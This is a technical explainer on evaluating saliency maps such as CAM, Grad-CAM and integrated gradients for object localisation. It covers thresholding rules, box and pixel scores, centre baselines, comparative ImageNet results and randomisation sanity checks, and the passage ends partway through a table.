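Two common ways to normalise a map are min-max normalisation, which subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, and max normalisation, which only divides by the highest value. If the raw values run from −0.1 to 0.4, a threshold of 0.2 corresponds to a raw value of 0 under min-max normalisation and 0.08 under max normalisation, so max normalisation gives a smaller object region.

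Suppose one cell of the map falls to −1.6. Under min-max normalisation, the same threshold now corresponds to a raw value of −1.2. Almost every other cell is above that, so the box covers the whole image. In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) found such low outliers in a fair number of class activation maps (CAMs). They proposed subtracting a low percentile of the values instead of the minimum. On ImageNet, this raised CAM's average score over three networks from 62.4% to 64.2%. For a variant of CAM on a dataset of bird photographs, the score rose from 60.6% to 67.9%. They used hand-drawn boxes to choose the percentile, so part of the gain may come from that extra information. Grad-CAM is less prone to this problem because its final ReLU removes negative values. If at least one cell is then zero, the two common normalisations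 give the same result.

Fong and Vedaldi compared three ways to set the threshold: a fraction of the normalised range, a share of the map's total "energy" (the sum of its values), and a multiple of the map's mean. The table applies them to a toy map of ten pixels with the values 10, 6, 3, 1 and six zeros, and to the same map with its top value raised to 100.

| Rule | Pixels kept | Pixels kept if the top value is 100 |
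|---|---|---|
| At least 0.5 on the normalised scale | 2 | 1 |
| The highest pixels that together hold 95% of the energy | 3 | 2 |
| At least half the mean | 4 | 2 |

One extreme pixel shrinks the object region under every rule, and vanilla gradient maps have many extreme pixels. Fong and Vedaldi searched for the best setting for each kind of map on a separate set of images with boxes. On the normalised scale, the best threshold was 0.05 for guided backpropagation, 0.25 for the vanilla gradient and 0.30 for Grad-CAM. Switching from this rule to a threshold set at a multiple of the map's mean cut guided backpropagation's error by about eight percentage points and Grad-CAM's by less than one, which reversed their order. A saliency method's rank by box score therefore depends partly on how well the method suits the thresholding rule.

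Many papers use a fixed threshold instead of searching for one. The original CAM paper used 20% of the map's maximum, and several later papers copied that value. Choe and colleagues object that a fixed threshold favours some methods over others. Several successors to CAM were designed to spread the map over more of the object. At a fixed threshold, a flatter map gives a larger box, which often looks like better localisation. When Choe and colleagues gave each method its own best threshold, most of the apparent progress disappeared.

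### Pass rates

The simplest summary of a set of images is the share that pass. In *known-class localisation*, the experimenter computes the map for the true class, so classification mistakes don't count. In *top-1 localisation*, the network's top prediction must also be the right class. In *top-5 localisation*, each of the network's top five predictions comes with a box, and the image passes if one of them has both the right class and a good enough box. Papers often report the share that fail instead, as top-1 or top-5 error.

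For CAM on ResNet-50, Choe and colleagues measured a pass rate of 64.2% when the class was known and 51.8% when the network also had to classify the image correctly. A better classifier would raise the second figure even if no map changed, so the two figures are not interchangeable. They found that methods that classified better did not generally localise better, and they recommend reporting classification and localisation separately.

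Their own measure, MaxBoxAcc, uses the known class and removes the choice of threshold. For N images, a binarisation threshold τ and an IoU pass mark δ,

BoxAcc(τ, δ) = (number of images whose box has IoU ≥ δ at threshold τ) / N

MaxBoxAcc(δ) = the highest value of BoxAcc(τ, δ) over all τ

MaxBoxAcc uses the same threshold τ for every image. If one image passes only with τ between 0.1 and 0.3, and another only with τ between 0.4 and 0.6, MaxBoxAcc for the pair is 50%, although each image would pass if its threshold were set separately.

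MaxBoxAcc drew a box around the largest connected region and used a pass mark of 0.5. The revised version, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the results for pass marks of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, using the best threshold for each. The 80 by 80 box from the dog example passes at 0.3 and 0.5 but fails at 0.7. MaxBoxAccV2 also draws a box around every connected region and keeps the best match, since the largest region isn't always the object. This is fairer to small objects, but a map that breaks into many pieces has more chances to match.

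A pass rate ignores how far a box's IoU is above the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, an IoU of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues, 2024) recommends the average IoU instead. In its ImageNet results, CAM has a slightly higher pass rate than a variant called Hide-and-Seek (64.1% against 63.8%) but a slightly lower average IoU (57.9% against 58.5%).

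### Scores that need no predicted box

The *pointing game* uses only the map's highest-valued pixel. If that pixel lies inside the annotated region, the image is a hit, and the score is the share of images that are hits. It needs no threshold, but the score doesn't measure how well the rest of the map fits the object. If the annotation is a box, a peak on the floor between a chair's legs also counts as a hit.

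Ties for a map's highest value can greatly affect its score. In a popular software package, a map scores a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the region. *Playing the network backward* (2026) points out that a pixel-level map usually has one highest-valued pixel, while a map made of uniform blocks can have hundreds or thousands. When the experimenters instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, the block-based methods lost most of their advantage.

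The peak of a coarse map can also miss a small object because of the grid. When software enlarges a Grad-CAM map by interpolation, the peak falls at the centre of a cell, so a small object between cell centres can't contain it. *SVD-Fusion CAM* estimates that an object should cover at least about 2 by 2 cells to avoid this. In its brain scans, the average pituitary tumour covered 0.9 of a cell in an 8 by 8 map, and Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of cases. The grid partly explains this low score, so the score would be poor evidence that the classifier ignored the tumour.

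Another score is the share of the map's energy that falls inside the region. It uses the whole map, but depends heavily on the object's size. A uniform map has 20% of its energy inside a box that fills 20% of the image. *SVD-Fusion CAM* therefore divides the energy share by the region's share of the image and calls the result *lift*. A uniform map has a lift of 1. On the brain scans, Grad-CAM's median energy share was only 3.4%, but its median lift was 1.65 because the tumours were small. The maximum lift is lower for larger objects, and is only 2 for an object that fills half the image.

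A related score uses only the ranking of the pixels. If the true box contains n pixels, the experimenter takes the n highest-ranked pixels in the map and computes the share p that lies inside the box. Since the two sets are the same size, one can convert p directly into an IoU between them:

IoU = p / (2 − p)

One way to score a map is to take as many of its top-ranked pixels as the true box contains and treat them as the predicted region. Two-thirds of these pixels must lie inside the box for an IoU of 0.5. This score needs no separate threshold, but it uses the true box to set the size of the predicted region.

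Some datasets have masks, which mark exactly which pixels belong to the object. The experimenter can then use *pixel average precision*. At each threshold, precision is the share of the selected pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that the threshold selects. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The score adds up the precision at each threshold multiplied by the gain in recall since the previous one:

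PxAP = Σₗ precision(τₗ) × [recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁)]

If six pixels are ranked from highest to lowest and the first, second and fourth belong to the object, each object pixel adds a third to recall, and the precision at those three points is 1, 1 and 3/4. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 0.92. A random ranking of many pixels would score roughly the fraction of pixels that belong to the object. Choe and colleagues pool the pixels from all images in a class, then average the scores across classes. They use this measure where masks exist, and box accuracy for ImageNet, which has only boxes.

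These measures can rank methods differently. On a set of everyday photographs, the *SVD-Fusion CAM* map peaked inside the box in 94.7% of images, against 89.0% for Grad-CAM. But when the experimenters kept only the parts of each map above half its maximum and measured their overlap with the box, Grad-CAM scored 38% and SVD-Fusion CAM 26%. The objects filled 44% of the image on average, so a compact map covered too little of the box. For objects that filled less than a tenth of the image, SVD-Fusion CAM had the highest overlap of all the methods tested.

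### The centre baseline

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so even a blind guess is fairly successful. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) used a centred rectangle covering half the area of every image as a baseline. This rectangle located ImageNet objects better than two published methods did.

Geometry explains much of this. Suppose an object's box is centred and has the same proportions as the image. Its IoU with the half-image rectangle is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 if it fills a quarter of the image, and 0.5/1 = 0.5 if it fills the whole image. Both pass, as does every size in between. At ImageNet's average box size, 35.8% of the image, the IoU would be about 0.72.

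Choe and colleagues use a round blob that fades outwards from the centre. The blob's width doesn't affect their measures, because they try every threshold and so get a centred box of every size. In video, *READ* (2026) found that a centre map also got substantial scores on several localisation measures, although it didn't depend on the clip or the model.

A pass rate of 50% or 60% therefore means little until the reader knows what the centre baseline scores on the same images. Only the difference between the two scores can come from the map. The baseline also has to use the same measure, because a centre box that does well on IoU for large objects may do badly in a pointing game on small ones. When Fong and Vedaldi limited their pointing game to photographs with at least two kinds of object and a target that filled less than a quarter of the image, the centre point's hit rate fell from 28%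 to 18%.

### Why the task needs some box labels

Water is a better sign of "duck" than a duck's feet are, so Choe and colleagues call finding objects from image labels alone an ill-posed problem, meaning that the labels don't determine the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that a patch showing feet comes from a duck photograph with probability 0.6, and a patch showing water with probability 0.8. Even a perfect map of these probabilities scores the water above the feet, so any threshold low enough to keep the feet also keeps the water.

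This map already has the true probabilities, so better training on the same labels would not help.

Using different training photographs might help separate the duck from the water. Suppose the training set has 100 water patches, 80 of them from duck photographs. If someone adds 60 water patches from photographs without ducks, the probability of "duck" given water falls to 80/160, or 0.5. A threshold of 0.55 now keeps the feet and drops the water. Choe and colleagues also suggest collecting more duck photographs in which the feet are visible.

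Their argument is about recovering every pixel of the object, but a box only has to reach an IoU of 0.5. A box can miss a duck's feet and still pass, but it is much more likely to fail if it includes the whole lake. How much the problem matters in practice depends on how often the background scores higher than a large part of the object.

Choe and colleagues argue that earlier researchers got round the problem by using location information without counting it as supervision. Some chose thresholds or other settings by looking at example maps, and others by checking scores on the test set. Choe and colleagues instead allow every method the same small set of boxes for tuning and keep the test images separate. For ImageNet, they drew 18,532 boxes on 10,000 extra photographs, ten per class.

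They acknowledge the objection that someone who has those boxes could train a model on them directly. When they did this with a simple model, it averaged 65.6% on ImageNet, against 62.4% for CAM.

Murtaza and colleagues think even this protocol is unrealistic. Someone who uses image labels because boxes are too expensive has no boxes for choosing a model, or for the images the method will run on. Yet MaxBoxAcc uses the test set's boxes to pick the best threshold. The team tested eight localisation methods on ImageNet and on bird photographs. To avoid using boxes, they chose the model by its classification accuracy and set each threshold with Otsu's method, which splits a map's values into two groups that are each as uniform as possible. CAM's pass rate fell from 70.4% to 29.4% on the birds and from 64.1% to 46.8% on ImageNet. By comparison, a box around the entire image would pass for about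 40% of ImageNet photographs.

Most of this loss comes from choosing the model and threshold without any information about location, not from losing the chance to tune the threshold on the test images. When Murtaza and colleagues chose both with boxes from a separate set, CAM still scored 63.9% on ImageNet and 69.2% on the birds. Classification accuracy is a poor substitute for boxes because localisation often peaks early in training and then declines, while classification continues to improve.

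One proposal is to replace the hand-drawn boxes used for tuning with "pseudo-boxes" drawn by existing software. One source is CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, which can produce a CAM for an object from its name. When CLIP's boxes were used to choose both the model and the threshold, CAM scored 63.9% on ImageNet and 68.0% on the birds. Lower-quality boxes from Selective Search, an older program that merges similar neighbouring regions, reduced the ImageNet score to 45.9%. A third source worked well, but it had been trained on hand-drawn boxes from other datasets, so the method still relied indirectly on human box labels.

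Choosing the model by its box score is a more basic mistake for someone who wants to explain a particular classifier. This may select a checkpoint from early in training, when the maps fit objects well but the model is worse at classifying, so the score would belong to a different model from the one in use.

### What a box score shows about the model

A faithful map can score badly when the classifier relies on context, and how badly depends on the measure. Dabkowski and Gal describe a dataset in which polar bears are the only class photographed with snow, so a classifier could recognise them by the snow alone. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight the snow, so the pointing game and the energy share would both score it close to zero against a mask of the bear.

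A map that highlights only the snow around a bear can still pass the box test if the bear is large enough. Because the snow surrounds the bear, the tightest rectangle around the snow is roughly the whole image. If the bear's box fills 20% of the photograph, the IoU is 0.2 and the map fails, but if it fills 60%, the IoU is 0.6 and the map passes. For large objects, a box score is therefore worth checking against a measure that uses individual pixels.

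A good score is no proof of faithfulness either, since the centre baseline passes on many images without using the classifier at all.

It is harder to find a real classifier for which a faithful map demonstrably scores badly. *SVD-Fusion CAM* offers a possible case from brain scans. The classifier was about equally good at recognising two types of tumour, gliomas and meningiomas, and the tumours were of similar size, at 3.9% and 4.7% of the image on average. The maps fitted them very differently:

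| Measure | Gliomas | Meningiomas |
|---|---|---|
| Median lift, SVD-Fusion CAM | 1.73 | 4.20 |
| Median lift, Grad-CAM | 1.30 | 3.01 |
| Peak inside the tumour, SVD-Fusion CAM | 23.6% | 75.1% |
| Peak inside the tumour, Grad-CAM | 9.4% | 46.9% |

The paper's explanation is that meningiomas have sharp edges, so the useful evidence is mostly inside the annotators' outline. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue, which swells and shifts, and the classifier may use these changes. If it does, a faithful map would mark tissue outside the outline and score lower.

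This is plausible, and it would explain why Grad-CAM shows the same gap. But the evidence that the maps were faithful is weaker. The new method scored best of those compared in a test that restores pixels in the order the map ranks them, but worse than most in a test that removes them in that order. Both results pool the tumour types, so they can't show that the glioma maps were faithful. A more direct check would be to hide the tissue around the gliomas and see whether the class score falls further than it does when the tissue around meningiomas is hidden.

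## How the four methods compare on ImageNet boxes

None of the four methods performs best in every comparison. Their ranking changes with the network, the measure and the rule for drawing the box. In some comparisons, most of the maps do no better than a box placed in the middle of the image. Because the comparisons use different measures, most of their figures can't be combined into a single ranking.

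### Early results for Grad-CAM, CAM and the vanilla gradient

When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM in 2016, they compared it with CAM and the vanilla gradient on ImageNet's validation images, using VGG-16. For Grad-CAM, they kept every pixel above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The table gives errors, so lower is better.

| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
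|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Vanilla gradient with GrabCut | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |

GrabCut is a program that separates an object from its background, starting from a rough guess. It turned the gradients into fuller regions, so the 61.12% score reflects GrabCut as well as the gradients. Grad-CAM's figure also varies somewhat, as its error was 59.7% in the separate test of its final ReLU.

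Misclassified images count as failures in the top-1 figures. VGG-16 classified 69.62% of the images correctly, and with Grad-CAM both the class and the box were right for 43.49% of all images. The box was therefore good enough for 43.49/69.62, or 62.5%, of the correctly classified images. The same calculation gives 64.3% for CAM and 55.8% for the gradient with GrabCut. CAM seems to have drawn slightly better boxes than Grad-CAM, and to have had a higher top-1 localisation error because rebuilding the network for CAM made it worse at classifying. This comparison is rough because the two networks don't classify exactly the same images correctly, but CAM's lower top-5 localisation error also supports it.

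Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, listed top-1 localisation errors for the same three methods on five networks:

| Network | Vanilla gradient | Grad-CAM | CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 65.17% | 71.16% | 67.19% |
| VGG-16 | 61.12% | 56.51% | 57.20% |
| DenseNet-121 | 67.49% | 75.29% | 55.37% |
| GoogLeNet | 61.31% | 74.26% | 60.09% |
| ResNet-101 | 57.97% | 64.84% | 48.34% |

Grad-CAM beats the gradient only on VGG-16, where the table repeats the 2016 figures, so its early advantage may have been specific to that network. DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 both end in global average pooling, so Grad-CAM and CAM should draw nearly the same boxes on them, yet their figures differ by 20 points on DenseNet-121 and 16 on ResNet-101. Muhammad and Yeasin took the figures for the gradient and CAM from an earlier paper, but not those for Grad-CAM. A difference in threshold, layer or software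 is a more likely cause of these gaps than a weakness in Grad-CAM.

The paper's own method, Eigen-CAM, makes a map from the dominant pattern in the last layer's feature maps, without using a class. Its error on VGG-16 was 47.67%, compared with 56.51% for Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM's figure includes every image that VGG-16 misclassified, and Eigen-CAM can't fail through misclassification. On the correctly classified images alone, Grad-CAM's error was 37.5%.

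### Three thresholding rules and a centre box

In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi scored boxes from GoogLeNet's saliency maps on about 50,000 validation images. A box could count as correct even if the network misclassified the image. The table gives the errors under their three thresholding rules, which they had tuned on separate images.

| Method | Fraction of the normalised range | Share of the energy | Multiple of the mean |
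|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 46.0% | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2% | 47.0% | 42.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% | 48.0% | 47.5% |

The vanilla gradient has the lowest error under every rule, which reverses the 2016 result.

Dabkowski and Gal supplied the missing baseline for this measure, a centred half-image rectangle with an error of 46.3%. Grad-CAM did worse than the rectangle under all three rules, and guided backpropagation did worse under two. With a threshold on the normalised range, the gradient beat the rectangle by 0.3 points, about as much as chance could produce on 50,000 images. The gradient's best result beat the rectangle by 4.6 points.

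In Dabkowski and Gal's table, the two published methods that did worse than the rectangle were CAM, at 48.1%, and layer-wise relevance propagation, at 57.8%. Grad-CAM, which they didn't list, would also have done worse. They listed only the best result for the gradient and for guided backpropagation, so their table makes both look more reliable than the three columns above do.

### All four methods on the same images

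Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, drew boxes with all four methods. They used VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, and the first 2,000 validation images. Their three thresholding rules used a fixed value on the normalised map, a fixed share of the image's pixels, and a multiple of the map's mean. The table gives the errors for the four methods and for Guided Grad-CAM.

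| Method | Fixed value | Fixed share of pixels | Multiple of the mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 44% | 51% | 48% | 44% |
| SmoothGrad | 47% | 49% | 47% | 47% |
| Grad-CAM | 49% | 51% | 48% | 48% |
| Guided backpropagation | 48% | 52% | 49% | 48% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 46% | 49% | 45% | 45% |

Integrated gradients achieves the lowest error of the four methods, but only with the fixed-value rule. With the other two rules, SmoothGrad has a lower error than integrated gradients.

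An error rate p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.1 percentage points for p = 0.48 and n = 2,000. If each method were tested on a separate set of 2,000 images, the difference between two methods would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. By that measure, the four-point lead of integrated gradients over Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation is about 2.5 standard errors, and its three-point lead over SmoothGrad is about 1.9. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because all the methods ran on the same images and some images are easy for every method. The lead of integrated gradients is therefore probably not due to chance in the choice of images, but the one-point difference between SmoothGrad and the two methods behind it could easily be.

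The thresholds are a bigger worry. Elliott and colleagues tried 20 settings for each of the first two rules and 210 for the third, and they don't mention using separate images for the search. If they chose the settings on the same 2,000 images they scored, all the errors are somewhat too low, possibly by a different amount for each method.

The comparison had no centre baseline. If its images were typical of the validation set, a centred half-image rectangle would have had an error of about 46%. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad would then have done no better than the rectangle, and integrated gradients would have done about two percentage points better.

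The paper mainly presents a new method, which searches for a tiny change to the image that alters the classification without much altering the activations in the network's middle layers. The method then marks the pixels that changed. Its best version had an error of 41%. However, Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to hold steady using results on the first 1,000 images, half of the test set, so the three-point lead over integrated gradients may partly result from that tuning.

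### Counting pixels inside the box

Schulz and colleagues avoided thresholds by measuring the share of a map's highest-ranked pixels that lay inside the true box, where a higher share means better localisation. They used 11,849 validation images whose boxes covered less than a third of the picture.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.439 | 0.399 |
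| Guided backpropagation | 0.388 | 0.373 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.363 | 0.393 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Random ranking | 0.167 | 0.167 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM performs best of the four methods and integrated gradients performs worst. On VGG-16, all four lie between 0.373 and 0.399, and integrated gradients nearly matches the best methods. A recommendation based on one network's results would therefore not be supported by the other's.

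All the methods beat a random ranking by a wide margin, but a centre box would be a harder baseline, and the table doesn't include one. The scores are also low in absolute terms. Grad-CAM's 0.465 corresponds to an IoU of only about 0.30. Schulz and colleagues' method, which adds noise to the feature maps to find regions the network doesn't need, scored 0.620 on ResNet-50 and 0.593 on VGG-16, so background inside the boxes doesn't fully explain the gradient methods' low scores.

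A second version of the vanilla gradient scored only 0.259 on ResNet-50 and 0.276 on VGG-16. The difference is probably that this version keeps the signs of the gradients, so useful pixels with negative gradients rank at the bottom.

Schulz and colleagues also scored the same ResNet-50 maps against the same boxes by energy share. The basic gradient map came first on this measure because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum, so the researchers rejected it as a measure.

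Guided Grad-CAM has the most consistent results in these two studies. It scores highest in the table on both networks, and in the box test by Elliott and colleagues its best error was lower than Grad-CAM's or guided backpropagation's.

### Object masks instead of boxes

Choe and colleagues tested three of the four methods, along with CAM, on 5,000 photographs from OpenImages. They scored the methods against object masks instead of ImageNet boxes, so the results show how the methods perform when background in the corners of a box no longer counts as part of the object. Scores are pixel average precision in per cent, and higher is better.

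| Method | VGG | Inception | ResNet-50 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 59.2 | 63.6 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.7 | 57.5 |
| Vanilla gradient | 55.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 | 54.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.2 | 54.6 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 49.1 | 48.3 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| Centre baseline | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |

SmoothGrad's three scores average 45.7, but the paper lists their mean as 44.4 and gives it as 49.6 in the text. The text also has slightly different averages for the other gradient methods, such as 54.0 for the vanilla gradient and 57.1 for integrated gradients. The discrepancy matters most for SmoothGrad, because 49.6 is above the centre baseline and 45.7 is below it. With either set of averages, SmoothGrad is the weakest of the methods and integrated gradients is the best after CAM.

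Grad-CAM isn't in the table, but CAM is a reasonable stand-in because all three networks end in global average pooling. Choe and colleagues reused the networks they had trained and selected for testing CAM. This kept training differences out of the comparison but may have given CAM a small advantage.

They gave integrated gradients 50 steps and SmoothGrad 50 noisy copies, and heavily blurred all the pixel-level maps. They also computed integrated gradients with guided backpropagation in place of the ordinary gradient. This averaged 54.6, hardly better than guided backpropagation alone, and extra steps didn't help. They attribute this to guided backpropagation mostly marking edges. The images along the path from black to the photograph are dimmed copies with the same edges, so averaging their maps adds nothing.

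Choe and colleagues compared CAM with six successors on ImageNet. Earlier papers had reported that top-1 localisation rose from 43.6% with CAM to 48.7% with these methods. Choe and colleagues tuned every method on the same boxes and used the best threshold for each. CAM then averaged 62.4% on MaxBoxAccV2 over three networks, compared with 48.9% for the centre baseline. Only Hide-and-Seek did better than CAM on average, by 0.2 points. Four others were 0.2 to 1.2 points worse than CAM, and the sixth was 9.9 points worse.

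CAM beat the centre baseline by 13.5 points but lost to the centred rectangle on GoogLeNet. The measures differ, but Choe and colleagues also give results at the single pass mark of 0.5, where CAM's error was between 34.7% and 38.9%, depending on the network, compared with 48.1% in Fong and Vedaldi. The networks differed, and Choe and colleagues also used hand-drawn boxes to choose the learning rate and the resolution of the map, then gave CAM its best threshold. This gap of roughly ten points for a single method is larger than any gap between the best results of the four methods on VGG-19. So CAM can clearly beat a centre box, but someone who uses it without tuning can't assume that it will.

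### Why the order changes

A box depends only on the outermost points of a region. Suppose an object fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels. A map that marks only the object's outline, two pixels wide, covers 784 of its 10,000 pixels, but the box around them is exact. A map that marks a solid square of 60 by 60 pixels in the middle of the object covers 3,600, but its box is too small to pass. Box scores can therefore favour methods that respond to edges, such as guided backpropagation, while mask scores favour methods that fill the object in.

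Grad-CAM does better in the pointing game than in box tests. When Fong and Vedaldi ran the pointing game on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, Grad-CAM's peak hit the target in 41.1% of cases, against 36.4% for the vanilla gradient, 32.7% for guided backpropagation and 27.9% for the centre of the image. In the same paper's box test, Grad-CAM had the highest error of the three methods under two of the three thresholding rules. Elliott and colleagues had a similar pointing-game result on PASCAL VOC, also a set of everyday photographs, where Grad-CAM scored 86.6%, the gradient 76.3%, guided backpropagation 75.9% and the centre 69.6%.

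Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, ran the pointing game on 5,000 ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and two methods that hide parts of the image had similar scores, probably because ImageNet photographs usually show one large object, so the peak of almost any reasonable map falls inside that object's box. The only clear exception was layer-wise relevance propagation on ResNet-50, whose maps had strong noise at the edges of the image.

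PASCAL VOC and COCO each have a difficult subset of photographs with a small target and at least one other kind of object. On PASCAL VOC, Grad-CAM's lead over the gradient was 10 points on the full dataset and 17 on the difficult subset. On COCO, the lead shrank from 5 points to 2. The second object should help Grad-CAM, because its maps differ more between classes, but the smaller target should hurt it, because its grid is coarse. Which effect is larger may depend on the dataset and the network.

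Input size also affects the scores. When Elliott and colleagues enlarged the PASCAL VOC images by 50% before computing the maps, the gradient's score rose from 76.3% to 84.6% and Grad-CAM's from 86.6% to 89.1%. This cut Grad-CAM's lead from 10.3 to 4.5 percentage points, although enlarging the images added no information.

Blurring can move the peak of a pixel-level map from the background to the object. Suppose one row of a map has the values 0, 6, 0, 6, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, where the three sixes are on a dog and the nine is a stray speck on the wall. Replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours lowers the speck to 3 and raises the gaps between the sixes to 4, so the peak moves to the dog. Grad-CAM maps are already smooth, so blurring changes them much less, and a wide blur therefore helps the pixel-level methods more than it helps Grad-CAM.

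SmoothGrad's results may partly reflect this. On ResNet-50, it came second of the four in the test by Schulz and colleagues, well ahead of the vanilla gradient, but was 14 points behind the vanilla gradient in the test by Choe and colleagues. Schulz and colleagues used the settings that each method's inventors recommended, so SmoothGrad's averaging could help by suppressing isolated specks. In the other test, heavy blurring had already suppressed the specks for every method. This would explain why SmoothGrad gained nothing there, but not why it lost so much. Two possible causes are the noise level and the pooling of pixels from all the images in a class, which penalises a method if its values run higher in some images than in others.

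The thresholding rule can similarly favour a method. Integrated gradients had an error of 44% with a fixed threshold value and 51% with a fixed share of pixels. Keeping the same share in every photograph selects as many pixels for a small bird as for a bus, so it discards any information in the map about the object's size. All four methods did worse under this rule, and their errors were within three points of one another.

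The network affects some methods more than others. On ResNet-50, as on any network that ends in global average pooling, Grad-CAM's values are proportional to each position's contribution to the class score, except that it removes negative values. VGG-16 has several more layers between its last feature maps and the score, so Grad-CAM, which uses the average slope, only approximates each position's contribution. This could be why Grad-CAM did better on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16 in the pixel-counting test, even though its grid is coarser on ResNet-50.

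### Region-CAM and other recent work

Some newer methods aim mainly to cover the whole object. Cai and Abhayaratne (2025), in *Region-CAM*, build their map in four steps:

1. At several layers of the network, compute the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, set negative slopes to zero and add up the rest at each position.
2. Combine the grids from the different layers into one.
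3. At each of several layers, group positions with similar activations into clusters, which tend to follow the outlines of things in the image.
4. Replace each value in the combined grid with the average of its cluster, starting with the clusters from the deepest layer and ending with those from the shallowest.

The comparison uses VGG-16 on ImageNet's validation images. It includes Grad-CAM and two of its successors, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM, which use the gradient at each cell of a feature map rather than only the map's average gradient. The figures are top-1 localisation accuracies, so higher is better.

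| Method | At a chosen threshold | Average over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Region-CAM | 51.7% | 35.5% |
| LayerCAM | 47.2% | 27.3% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.4% | 28.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 43.6% | 26.6% |

Grad-CAM's 43.6% corresponds to an error of 56.4%, so the baseline was almost unchanged from 2016, nine years earlier. VGG-16 classified 70.0% of the images correctly. Dividing localisation accuracy by that figure, as before, shows that Region-CAM's box passed for about 74% of the correctly classified images and Grad-CAM's for about 62%. Region-CAM was ahead at every threshold. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ rank in opposite orders in the two columns because LayerCAM is more accurate at its best threshold but loses accuracy faster away from it.

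Without the averaging over clusters, Region-CAM scored 43.1%, slightly below Grad-CAM, so the whole improvement comes from that step. Cai and Abhayaratne say that the cluster boundaries are the same whichever class the map is for. Averaging makes the map fit the object better by spreading high values to pixels that resemble the ones with large slopes. If a network recognised a dog by its head, and the fur on the head and body fell into one cluster, the body would get high values too. This helps in drawing a box, but it may hide which part the network used.

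Cai and Abhayaratne also hid every region where a map exceeded 85% of its maximum and classified the images again. VGG-16's accuracy fell to 57.2% with Region-CAM and to 62.5% with Grad-CAM. They take this as evidence that Region-CAM finds the more important regions. But the area hidden by an 85% cut-off can differ between methods. Region-CAM gives similar values to whole clusters, so it probably hid a larger area, and hiding more of an image usually lowers accuracy more.

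The study doesn't include integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation or a centre baseline, so it adds evidence only about Grad-CAM and its relatives. SVD-Fusion CAM, from 2026, reported results on brain scans and everyday photographs, and these results can't be compared with ImageNet box scores. The two studies that scored all four methods on ImageNet boxes, by Elliott and colleagues and by Schulz and colleagues, used only VGG and ResNet networks. Their rankings disagree, and there is little reason to expect either to hold for a vision transformer, where "Grad-CAM" can mean many different maps.

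## Testing whether a map depends on the trained model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that, unlike a box score, involve the classifier, changing it while keeping the image the same. A network with random weights can't distinguish a dog from a train. If it produces the same map as the trained network, the map doesn't depend on anything learned in training.

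### The two tests

The first test randomises the weights:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised one layer at a time, keeping the trained weights in all the others, to see which layers each kind of map depends on.

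In the second test, the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network of the same design on the relabelled images, and compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the new network can only memorise them. In the experiments, such networks gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if the map for a CT scan, for example, stays the same after the diagnoses are randomised, it didn't explain anything about the relationship between the scan and its diagnosis.

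The weight test ran in 17 stages on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. It also used two small networks, one convolutional and one not, trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. The label test used only the small networks.

They compared the maps in three ways:

- *Rank correlation* orders the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orders. It is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. They computed it both with the signs and with absolute values.
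- *Structural similarity*, or SSIM, compares the average, the spread and the pattern of values in small windows, here 5 pixels wide. Identical maps score 1.
- *Histograms of gradients* count the directions of the edges in each 16 by 16 block of a map, and the experimenters correlate the counts. (These gradients are changes in brightness across the map, not slopes of the class score.)

As a check, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. Every measure came out within 0.002 of zero.

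### Which maps changed

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more broken up |
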